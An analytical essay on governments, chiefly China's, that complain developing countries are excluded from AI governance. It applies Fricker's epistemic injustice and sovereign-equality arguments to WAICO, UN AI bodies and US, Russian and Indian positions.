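# Claims of exclusion from AI governance made by governments that silence dissent or seek advantage

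## Epistemic injustice and complaints of exclusion from AI governance

AI governance covers the laws, technical standards and international agreements through which governments and companies try to control the development and use of artificial intelligence. Many developing countries have had little part in writing them, and their governments complain about it, as does China's. On 25 September 2025, China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke in New York at the launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, argued that developing countries deserve "greater representation and voice" and that AI governance cannot become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations".

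Ma's statement is an exclusion claim, a public statement that some countries or people unfairly have no part in judging or governing AI. It is awkward because the Chinese government censors the press and the internet at home and imprisons its critics, so it is asking on behalf of others for a hearing that it denies to many of its own citizens. It also has a good deal to gain if poorer countries come to see it as their champion. Neither fact shows that the complaint is wrong. Listeners who dismiss it may be ignoring a real injustice to people in dozens of countries who have no control over how Beijing treats its critics, but those who take it at face value may help a government that silences people gain influence by claiming to speak for others. Russia, which also jails critics, was among the 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai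 in July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

### Fricker's two forms of injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker developed terms that describe part of this complaint, though she was writing about individuals, not states. Her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* describes a kind of wrong done to people specifically as knowers, and divides it into two forms, testimonial and hermeneutical.

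Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice about who a speaker is leads a hearer to give them less credibility than they are due. Fricker's main example in *Testimonial Injustice* (2007) is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white girl. The defence shows that her attacker led with his left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury convicts him. On Fricker's reading, prejudice has so distorted the jurors' judgement that they sincerely disbelieve Robinson, rather than secretly believing him and convicting him out of cynicism.

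Fricker defines testimonial injustice fairly narrowly. She holds that a hearer should match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is offering the truth, so low trust is no injustice where the evidence warrants it. Even mistakenly low trust may not be one. Fricker imagines a philosopher who discounts a fellow ethicist's opinion on an ethical question because a website lists him under medical sciences and she takes him for a medical doctor. The philosopher's error may be careless, but it isn't a testimonial injustice because it doesn't come from an ethically bad prejudice. The worst cases are "systematic", meaning that the speaker faces the same prejudice in work, law, education and politics as well as in conversation.

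An official commits a testimonial injustice by doubting an Ethiopian engineer's report of a faulty AI system because the engineer is Ethiopian. Doubting a foreign ministry's figures because the ministry has published false ones before is different, since that doubt is based on evidence.

AI systems can themselves give some speakers too little credit. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) write peer reviews of scientific papers, and varied the authors' institution, gender, seniority and publication history. The models consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. Seniority and past publications also mattered, and could tip the decision on a borderline paper. An institution's rank does not follow a person everywhere, as some identities do, so this is not obviously Fricker's central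 case, though it may come close for researchers in countries with few highly ranked universities. A model also presumably bears no ill will. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024), which extends Fricker's scheme, deals with this by tracing the problem to the training data, and calls it "amplified" testimonial injustice when a system magnifies the social biases it has absorbed.

AI models sometimes favour people from poorer countries. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) tested five models by asking each to play a professor who could share a paywalled article, a private dataset or a CV with only one of two people, one from the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and one from the Global South. Three large commercial models favoured the Southern requester, mostly when that person's country was poorer. The other two, small models with publicly available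 weights, favoured the Northern requester regardless of the countries' incomes. The test measured who receives a scarce resource, not who is believed, so it does not overturn the peer-review result, but it is evidence against assuming that AI systems are always biased against the South.

Hermeneutical injustice arises before anyone has judged whether to believe the speaker. It is a disadvantage people suffer because shared concepts, which they had little part in shaping, do not fit their experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives Fricker's example of sexual harassment. Before women's groups developed the concept, a woman whose employer harassed her had no ready way to explain to others, or even to herself, what was wrong. The lack of a shared concept harmed her but not her employer, and no single person need have been at fault for it.

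Image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions, offer a close parallel in AI. Developers test them against lists of harms such as violence or sexual content. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, where 524 participants submitted more than 26,000 examples of pictures they judged harmful. Some fell outside the usual lists. Participants in Ghana objected to a picture of Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, which breaks a local taboo, and to one of a man waving with his left hand. In Karnataka, a request for a picture of Indian children greeting their elders with respect produced a handshake, but the participant expected the children to touch the elders' feet. The participants were all university students, so their views may differ from those of others in their communities.

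Rastogi and colleagues call this mismatch "normative dissonance" and do not present it as hermeneutical injustice. It also differs from the harassment case because the Ghanaian students knew what was wrong with the picture, while the people who wrote the harm categories did not. Later philosophers have widened Fricker's account to cover such cases. Elizabeth Anderson, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, points out that people who deal mostly with one another tend to converge on a common view of the world. If they belong to an advantaged group and seldom meet anyone else, they may be unable to understand what outsiders tell them, even if none of them is prejudiced. The injustice, if there is one, is that the people affected had no part in drawing up the categories. This does not mean that developers must block every picture that breaks a taboo somewhere.

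Anderson's point probably best connects Fricker to Ma's speech. A committee of delegates from a few rich countries could write AI standards in good faith and still miss what matters elsewhere, because none of them had lived with it.

### What diplomats say

Diplomats seldom use the term "epistemic injustice". Ma spoke of representation and voice. China's president, Xi Jinping, used closer language in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI" and offered training, infrastructure and cooperation as the remedy, but did not discuss whom listeners believe. At the first session of the Global Dialogue that month, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, preferred the term "digital sovereignty". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI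 Divides"*, explained this as each country's right to choose its AI products without pressure to take sides.

The description of exclusion as epistemic injustice comes from analysts. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) applies both of Fricker's forms of epistemic injustice to speakers of languages that AI systems handle badly. *Lost in Translation* (2026) identifies "representation gaps and epistemic harm" as one of four patterns of risk from interviews with experts.

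Ma asked for a voice for states, but the knowers in Fricker's book are people. Whether a state can itself be a knower is a question for the metaphysics of groups, and the complaint does not depend on the answer. It assumes only that leaving a state out can wrong the people who live there. If Ghana has no delegate on a body that sets safety rules, Ghanaians have one less way to bring what they know, about fishing taboos or anything else, into those rules.

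### Three defects, and why none makes a claim false

Critics of exclusion claims tend to treat several objections as one, but these can be separated into three defects. A claim is *inconsistent* if the speaker silences people at home, has a *strategic motive* if the speaker gains from making it, and *lacks a mandate* if the speaker has no authority from those it speaks for.

Suppose an international committee sets safety standards for AI systems that steer cargo ships, and a government says that the twelve coastal states of its region have no seat on the committee. Three hypothetical governments might say this.

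- **Arvenia** closes newspapers that criticise its president. It is landlocked, has no AI companies and expects no favours in return. The twelve coastal states, all democracies, asked it in writing to speak for them because it chairs the regional council this year. Its claim is inconsistent with its conduct at home, and has neither of the other defects.
- **Belmark** has a free press and the same written request from the twelve. It also has a large company that sells navigation software, which would win contracts if the twelve had votes. Here the only defect is strategic motive.
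- **Corsa** has a free press and nothing to sell. Its minister read about the committee, was indignant, and made the speech without asking anyone. Several of the twelve would have preferred to negotiate quietly for themselves. Corsa lacks a mandate, and that is all.

The three governments have made the same claim about the same committee, so it cannot be true when Corsa makes it and false when Arvenia does. The committee's membership list determines whether it is true. A fourth government with none of their defects could make the same claim in good faith a week after the committee had admitted all twelve states, and the claim would be false. Whether the exclusion is *unfair* depends on such things as how many ships the twelve states have and how much an accident would harm them, not on who raised the complaint.

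The defects still matter. Often there is no membership list, or the list shows who attended but not who had influence, so a listener has to rely partly on the speaker's word. A motive to exaggerate is then a fair reason for caution, and on Fricker's own rule it is not unjust to lower one's trust to fit the evidence. Speakers also usually make claims about themselves, such as "we speak for these states", which depends on a mandate in a way that "these states have no seat" does not.

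China's statements contain both sorts of claim. Xi described the founding of WAICO as a move to "answer the call of the Global South", which is partly a claim about whom China answers to. Johanna Costigan doubts that claim in the DigiChina forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, because China's insistence that it belongs to the developing world becomes less credible as its economic power grows. Uruguay had a stronger claim to speak for developing countries in Geneva in July 2026, when its delegation delivered the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) for their main bloc at the UN. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the same DigiChina forum that WAICO is a way of pushing developing countries towards Chinese AI technology. China's complaint of exclusion could still be roughly right even if that is its motive, and Costigan also writes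 of the "arguable reality of exclusion" that China offers to protect these countries from.

Others with different interests make much the same complaint. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), by two independent scholars, describes Western governments and companies as dominating the rules and often sidelining everyone else's priorities. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a summit in India that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase, but the South Centre is a think tank of developing-country governments, including China's, so it is a less independent source. This agreement does not prove the claim, but it does mean that discrediting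 China would not be enough to refute it.

### Four views and three disputed questions

People who accept all of this still disagree about how to treat an exclusion claim from a government that silences its critics. Some hold that every state is owed an equal voice, however it governs at home, because of sovereign equality, the principle that all states have equal legal status. Others hold that a government that punishes dissent loses the moral standing to blame others for not listening. Some would judge the claim on its evidence, regardless of which government makes it, and others would bypass governments and hear from the excluded people directly.

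Three factual questions bear on the choice between these views. Does censorship make a government's reports about AI less reliable? Do the new initiatives, especially China's, give developing countries more say, or only a new patron? And does talking about inclusion eventually force governments to act on what they have said?

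## What governments have said about exclusion from AI governance

When Ma Zhaoxu asked in New York for more "representation and voice" for developing countries, he was repeating words China had used in October 2023. Its foreign ministry used them again in October 2026. China has changed its proposed remedy more than its wording. In 2023 it wanted the UN to discuss a new institution for governing AI, but by July 2026 it had launched one itself, in Shanghai and outside the UN.

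### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent it to the Secretary-General, and the UN published the text as *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The Initiative is a non-binding list of principles.

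One of the two complaints in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is about who makes the rules. The initiative calls for more representation and voice for developing countries, and for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries", but it doesn't name anyone who has kept them out. As remedies, it proposes assistance to poorer countries and talks "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI.

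The other complaint is about access to the technology. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries from developing AI, and objects to disruption of the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It doesn't name a country here either, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and tightened the rules the day before Xi's speech. Officials had presumably drafted the Initiative before then, so the timing is weak evidence that it refers to the chip controls. But the wording fits those controls closely, and China was their main target in 2023.

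A government could accept one complaint without the other. Kenya, for example, might want a vote on safety standards but have no opinion on whether an American company should sell processors to China. China gains strategically from putting both complaints in one document, because it can then present its own trade dispute as part of a wider injustice to the developing world.

Parts of the Initiative would also benefit governments that silence critics. It gives all countries equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", so a state's claim does not depend on how it treats its citizens. Under the Initiative, AI suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". These demands are reasonable from a small state worried about foreign propaganda, but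 they would also help a government that wants foreign chatbots to avoid its banned subjects. China does invite "civil organizations, and individuals" to take part in governing AI, although it usually allows them less of a role at home.

### From the UN resolution to the Shanghai proposal

China next took the issue to the UN General Assembly, which adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution in July 2024 on AI capacity-building, or helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need. *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay (Basu, 2026), describes the resolution as tying AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, so there is no list of states for and against. No government objected strongly enough to force a vote, but some may not have actively supported the resolution.

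The United States was among the countries that let it pass. In March 2024 it had won consensus for its own resolution on AI and sustainable development, so for a few months the two rivals were saying fairly similar things at the United Nations about poorer countries and AI.

China also set up a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which holds seminars and other events. Basu puts its membership at eighty countries and UN entities, with China and Zambia as co-chairs. Zambia's role helps China answer the charge that it speaks for developing countries without asking them, but only partly, because a government that joins a seminar group has not authorised China to speak for it.

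These efforts focus on lack of capacity. On this view, countries are behind because they lack engineers, data centres and money, and the remedy is training and shared technology. China would gain goodwill, contacts in ministries and probably customers. According to Basu, Chinese companies such as Huawei, the telecommunications and chip maker, already hold important positions in the AI infrastructure of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, and their products are often cheaper and quicker to install than Western ones.

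Li Qiang, China's premier, warned at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 that AI could become a game for a few countries and companies. His warning came closer than the 2023 text to identifying who does the excluding. He also announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed the organisation that became WAICO. According to Fudan University, more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions attended the conference.

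The plan's thirteen points cover safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, among other things. It calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. The WAICO proposal had little detail at that stage, and Basu still found its functions unclear ten months later.

### WAICO's legal status, members and seat

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is based in Shanghai. It is therefore not a UN agency, though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The next day, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called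 WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table".

The treaty needs three ratifications to enter into force under Article 15, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The standing committee of China's legislature approved China's ratification on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision, which Beijing Daily published as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that the organisation was still in preparation, as Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. By that account, the agreement was not yet in force in early November, and WAICO had no binding membership, though it had a host city and a list of signatories.

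Guo said there were 38 founding members. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 of them as of 7 August.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined by 7 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (with Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
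| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Several of these governments, including those of Belarus, Iran and Myanmar, imprison people for criticising them. But WAICO also includes Brazil, Senegal and South Africa, which have competitive elections and a lively press, so it is not simply a group of governments that silence dissent. It also doesn't represent the Global South as a whole, since India, Nigeria, Mexico, Egypt and Bangladesh are missing from the August list. SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but about 1.4 billion of those people live in China.

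Any state may apply to join WAICO. According to Magliveras, Article 10 sets no criteria for membership and leaves approval of applications to the Council, WAICO's decision-making body. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and decides by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision. Magliveras mentions no veto or extra votes for China.

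He is more concerned about the early months, when WAICO might have only three members. Two would then make a quorum, and he calculates that a single vote in favour could decide a matter. That could happen only if the other member abstained, since one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds. He is right, though, that such a small organisation would defeat its own purpose.

WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include training, aligning its members' technical standards and governance rules, and promoting "convergence" with the UN's work. It is also to be a commercial platform that matches supply with demand among its members, and China has much more to supply than Lesotho or Togo. Xinhua counts more than 6,200 Chinese AI companies and values the country's core AI industries in 2025 at over 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion. Magliveras also notes that WAICO may earn revenue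 from cooperative projects and, with the Council's approval, accept money from companies and individuals.

The agreement also bears on the dispute over chips, because one of WAICO's stated purposes is an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing AI, and China regards American export controls as discriminatory. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* links the founding to tightening US controls on advanced chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). Beijing has portrayed these controls as a means of preserving technological hegemony. China Daily contrasts American limits on chip exports, which Washington justifies by national security, with a China that presents itself as "the champion of global inclusiveness".

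China's complaint about exclusion from AI governance is much more convincing when made about Lesotho than about China itself. China is shut out of part of the chip market, but that limits its access to a technology, not its part in decisions about the technology's risks. It has taken part in the UN's negotiations on AI, and the UN has adopted a resolution it proposed.

### Discourse power

The Chinese policy term for this kind of influence is *huayuquan*, usually translated as "discourse power". It means the ability to be heard internationally and to shape the terms of debate. *Quan* can mean either a right or a power, so the word can suggest a fair hearing or an ability to steer what others say. In May 2021 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should have international discourse power to match its national strength and global standing.

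The term shows that China's leadership treats influence over international debate as a national goal, which probably extends to AI. Xi was speaking in 2021 about China's own standing rather than that of countries such as Zambia, so the doctrine gives some reason to expect that China's AI diplomacy will serve China first. Foreign analysts sometimes go further and take the term as proof that Chinese talk of inclusion is a cover for ambition.

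Wanting influence does not establish a government's motive for any particular speech. A government can want influence and also believe that poorer countries are treated unfairly, and supporting a popular and justified complaint is a good way to gain influence. A Chinese request for a "voice" is also not necessarily a bid for discourse power, which is a different term in Chinese. When Guo asked in October 2026 for more "voice" for developing countries, the Chinese text in *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Li and Xie, 2026) used *fayanquan*, the right to speak, as a participant might have in a meeting.

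The spread of Chinese vocabulary is a better sign of the policy at work. In the English version of his remarks, Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), Guo also said that China "advocates for respecting the digital sovereignty of all countries". Jia Guide had argued for digital sovereignty in Geneva three months earlier. If the phrase "digital sovereignty" starts to appear in texts that China did not draft, China will have gained discourse power in the full sense.

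Guo's remarks also show how far the proposed remedy for exclusion has shifted towards access to technology. He said every country has a right to the basic capabilities for developing AI independently, and he presented this as a condition for a fairer system of global governance. The argument has some merit, because a ministry with no AI engineers will struggle to use a seat on a standards committee. But a country could receive extensive training and equipment and still have no say over the rules.

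Basu is more critical of China's motives, arguing that Beijing wants to rewrite the norms of AI governance to suit its "authoritarian interests", and that offering technology and shaping the language of UN texts are two parts of one strategy. He suggests that a Chinese language model sold abroad might censor material about the right to protest. His main evidence is the history of the internet. China built the Great Firewall, its system for blocking foreign websites, when the United States was promoting an open internet, and few countries copied it at first. Iran, Russia, India and Indonesia now also use shutdowns, content blocking or surveillance.

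That history only partly supports him. Basu attributes the spread of these controls mainly to each country's domestic politics, and he doubts that developing countries will adopt the Chinese vision wholesale. He adds that the United States shaped the earlier internet order to reflect democratic values and benefit Western companies. On that reading, China's motive is ordinary for a great power, though a world that followed China's norms would be less free. His finding in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institutions is already out of date, since more than thirty had signed up to one two months later.

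### Russia, India and the United States

Russia mostly makes the complaint jointly with other governments. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in which they put the UN at the centre and asked for attention to the needs of the Global South. Magliveras reports that a Russian expert council suggested WAICO could be seen as an offshoot of BRICS. Russia has also joined a declaration on AI by leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc. According to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, the declaration is on behalf of nine states, all of which are also on WAICO's list.

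The RCC is a regional communications body whose members include Russia and several other former Soviet states. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) welcomes WAICO as a step towards "balanced rules of the game" that serve countries still building their digital capacity as well as the technologically advanced ones. Western governments have barred Russia from buying advanced chips since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so it gains both from a friendly supplier and from any agreed principle against such restrictions. Russia is also a permanent member of the UN Security Council, which makes it hard to see as a typical victim of exclusion from international decisions.

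India shares much of the complaint but has kept its distance from China's institutions. It joined the BRICS statement, and in February 2026 it hosted an AI summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series after Britain, South Korea and France. Hosting the summit was itself a way of making the case for inclusion, since a developing country was now setting the agenda. But India is not on the August list of WAICO members or among the nine states in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's declaration, although it belongs to that organisation.

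India's stake seems to be that it competes with China to lead the Global South and wants foreign investment in its own AI industry. A Shanghai-based organisation would not obviously help with either. India holds competitive elections, but it also blocks online content and shuts down the internet, as Basu points out, so the charge of inconsistency applies to it too, in a milder form. India still agrees that a few rich countries have too much control over AI, and this is useful evidence on the factual question because India has little wish to help Beijing.

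The United States has changed its position more than any of the other governments. In September 2024 the Biden administration launched a Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with eight American technology companies, which promised more than $100 million for access to AI, training and local data in developing countries. Its premise, that much of the world risked being left behind, was close to China's. The commercial interest was also similar, because the partners included companies that sell chips, cloud computing and AI models.

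Under Donald Trump, the US government has largely stopped using the language of inclusion but still pursues sales of American AI. In July 2025, the month of Li's speech in Shanghai, Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology, from chips to applications. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that month, also covers diplomacy, but Basu finds that this part is limited to countering Chinese influence in international bodies. At the New Delhi summit, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." The "stack" is the layers of technology an AI service needs, including chips, data centres and models.

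On this view, a country without AI needs a supplier and would gain little from a seat on a committee, so this is hardly an exclusion claim. The administration has also cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff. At the start of 2026, it left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build technical skills. Basu argues that these withdrawals have made China's offer look better.

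The United States still works through some international forums. On 2 September 2026, innovation ministers from the Group of 20 (G20), including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents this as the beginning of an American answer to WAICO. It also complains that China put "World" in the name and left out the United States, which is misleading because any state may apply to join. The G20 is more restricted. Only five of the 37 countries on WAICO's August list are G20 members in their own right, although the African Union also has a seat.

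### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has the widest membership of any of these forums, and its new AI bodies are the ones the Global South, speaking as a bloc, has asked for. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and report each year to the Dialogue, where governments discuss policy. The Dialogue's sessions are in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

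Pan (2025), in *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*, reported two of the speeches for Xinhua. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, said it was vital that developing countries participate fully in shaping AI governance, on principles of sovereignty, fairness and transparency. It wanted an international framework to secure fair access to AI and keep gaps from widening. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the new bodies as a way to pool knowledge and build capacity, especially for developing countries. Critics accuse the EU, among other powers, of writing the rules for everyone else, so its support suggests that the two blocs did not dispute the principle of wider participation.

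Xi described WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South". In Iraq's speech, the G77, which has more than 130 members, asked for a full part in governing AI through the UN. It did not ask for a separate organisation in Shanghai. China chose that form, though WAICO may still serve the same end, and the governments that signed its agreement evidently thought it worth trying.

No state forced a vote on the resolution in August 2025, but the agreement did not last. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

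Neither body has the power that Kratsios objected to. Magliveras observes that the UN's work on AI cannot produce binding law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. The American worry makes more sense as a concern that governments and courts may gradually come to treat an official panel's findings as a standard, even if no state has agreed to be bound by them. That would be a stronger reason to watch the panel closely than to keep it from existing, particularly for a government that can publish its own assessments and has most of the leading AI companies on its territory.

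The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, the same month as the signing in Shanghai. At the session, Uruguay spoke for the G77 and China's ambassador argued for digital sovereignty. Basu had predicted in May that China would use WAICO to build agreement among its members before coordinating their positions at the UN. Magliveras thinks WAICO's influence could be more formal. He argues that if it ever produced binding rules on AI, the UN could hardly leave it out of the Dialogue. WAICO has no such rules yet, and the 2027 session in New York will be the first that its members could attend with the organisation's backing.

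## The view that every state is owed an equal voice however it governs at home

Belarus and Denmark will both have the right to speak at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in 2027, and neither will first have to show that it treats its critics well. Many governments think all AI governance should work this way. They appeal to sovereign equality, the principle that all states have equal legal status. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the whole organisation on the "sovereign equality of all its Members". The Charter did not require members to hold elections, and the founding members included the Soviet Union and Saudi Arabia.

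### Democracy among states

Xi Jinping announced a wider programme based on this principle, the Global Governance Initiative, in Tianjin on 1 September 2025. It covers finance, trade, climate and outer space as well as AI, which makes it broader than the similarly named AI initiative of 2023. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) calls sovereign equality the "foremost premise" of global governance. The ministry says equality means that other states respect a country's sovereignty and dignity, stay out of its domestic affairs and let it choose its own social system, and that every country takes part in global decisions, and benefits from them, as an equal.

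China's foreign ministry wants "greater democracy" in international relations, meaning more weight for the majority of countries. The foreign minister, Wang Yi (2025), wrote in *Deeply Understanding the Major Historical Significance of the Global Governance Initiative* that every country should have its voice heard. China's State Council Information Office made the fullest argument in its June 2026 white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. The paper argues that countries trust one another and accept the resulting rules only if all of them took part as equals. It also calls for "equal rights" in AI governance.

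Critics call it hypocritical for a government without competitive elections to ask for democracy abroad. Defenders of sovereign equality answer that the principle concerns relations between states, not between a state and its citizens. In a block of twelve flats where the owners vote on repairs and each flat has one vote, a domineering father might decide everything without consulting his wife or grown-up children. He can still demand his vote on the roof without contradicting himself, because the rule he relies on gives a vote to each flat, however its household makes decisions. It would also be hard for his neighbours to justify excluding him from the vote and then charging him a share of the repairs.

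This answer works if states are owed an equal voice because they are independent, meaning that no state is another's master. It works much less well if the reason is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The father would then have to explain why his wife, who is also affected when the roof leaks, has no say. Chinese officials give both reasons. The ministry describes the people of all nations as "the fundamental actors in global governance", but then lists only what they should receive from it, such as a greater sense of safety and well-being. It doesn't mention any way for them to disagree with their own government's position.

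China also departs from equality between states where another rule suits it better. It is one of five countries with a veto in the UN Security Council, and although it supports more seats there for developing countries, it has not offered to give up its own veto. In the white paper, it asks the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to realign its members' quotas, which largely determine their votes, with the realities of the world economy. This means asking for votes to follow economic weight, which would probably help China a good deal but Lesotho hardly at all. Smaller countries can fairly object to this inconsistency, though the United States cannot, since it also has a Security Council veto and has the largest vote in the IMF.

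The principle is nonetheless popular. The State Council Information Office reports that nearly 160 countries and international organisations support the initiative, and that more than 60 countries have joined a Group of Friends to promote it. A government can welcome a list of principles without committing to much, and China may not spend much on them. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the white paper as a balancing act between global ambitions and financial restraint. Still, fewer than 160 governments jail their critics, so the appeal of sovereign equality must extend well beyond those that want protection from scrutiny.

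### Shared risks and the problem of who decides

Someone who distrusts Beijing completely could still hold this view, because AI risks cross borders. If a company in California releases a model that helps criminals shut down hospital computers, a hospital in Minsk is as exposed as one in Copenhagen. Belarusians can't vote out their government, but excluding it from talks about the model would leave them with no representative there rather than a better one.

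In *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020), Tom Ginsburg estimated that less than half of the world's population lived in full or even "flawed" democracies. Ginsburg, a law professor at the University of Chicago, does not favor authoritarian governments, so he has no reason to understate the figure. By that estimate, a rule admitting only democracies would also leave out most of the people whom AI might harm.

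If a state's voice depended on how it governs at home, somebody would have to decide which states qualify. Ginsburg places Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela near the boundary, as countries that held elections while their leaders undermined the courts and free speech. Powerful states would have the most influence over these decisions, and he notes that democracies are willing to work with authoritarian governments when it benefits them. The United States might well find reasons to admit Saudi Arabia, a partner, and to refuse Cuba. The legal scholar Thomas Franck argued in 1992 that international law was developing a right to democratic government. Ginsburg reports the political theorist John Dryzek's objection that such a right would make undemocratic states illegitimate members of the international community, which could give others an excuse to invade them.

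A test of conduct needs a judge that most states trust, and there isn't one. Letting all states judge together has not worked well. When the UN reformed its human rights body in 2006, it expected members of the new Human Rights Council to have good human rights records. But the members elected by the General Assembly included Bahrain, Cuba, Qatar, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia when Ginsburg was writing, and China has served six terms.

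These are good arguments for letting every state in, but they don't show that every state should have an *equal* voice. A body could admit all of them and weight their votes by population. Nauru has about 12,000 people and India about 1.4 billion, so under one vote per state a Nauruan has more than 100,000 times the voting weight of an Indian. Small states can reasonably answer that India would otherwise outvote them on everything. But the argument from shared risk was about protecting people, not about protecting states from one another.

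### Rawls on governments that consult their people

In *The Law of Peoples* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that liberal societies should treat some, but not all, undemocratic societies as equals. He used a thought experiment he called the original position, in which representatives of different peoples choose principles for dealing with one another without knowing how large, rich or strong their own people are. He ran the experiment first with liberal democracies only, and then with what he called decent hierarchical peoples. Both groups chose the same principles, which include a short list of human rights and respect for the sovereignty of peoples that honour those rights.

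As Rawls defines it, a decent people does not attack its neighbours. Its government respects basic rights, such as the right to life and freedom from slavery, and its judges sincerely believe that the law serves the common good. It need not hold competitive elections. In the 1999 book that grew out of the essay, also called *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls imagines a Muslim country, Kazanistan, that reserves its highest offices for Muslims but lets people of other religions practise freely. It consults its people through the groups they belong to, such as religious communities or trades.

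Rawls makes dissent an essential part of this consultation. Members of a group may object to what the government does. Officials must take the objection seriously and give a conscientious reply, and may not refuse to listen by claiming that the objectors are incompetent to understand. The objectors don't have to accept the reply, and may protest again if they explain why they are still dissatisfied.

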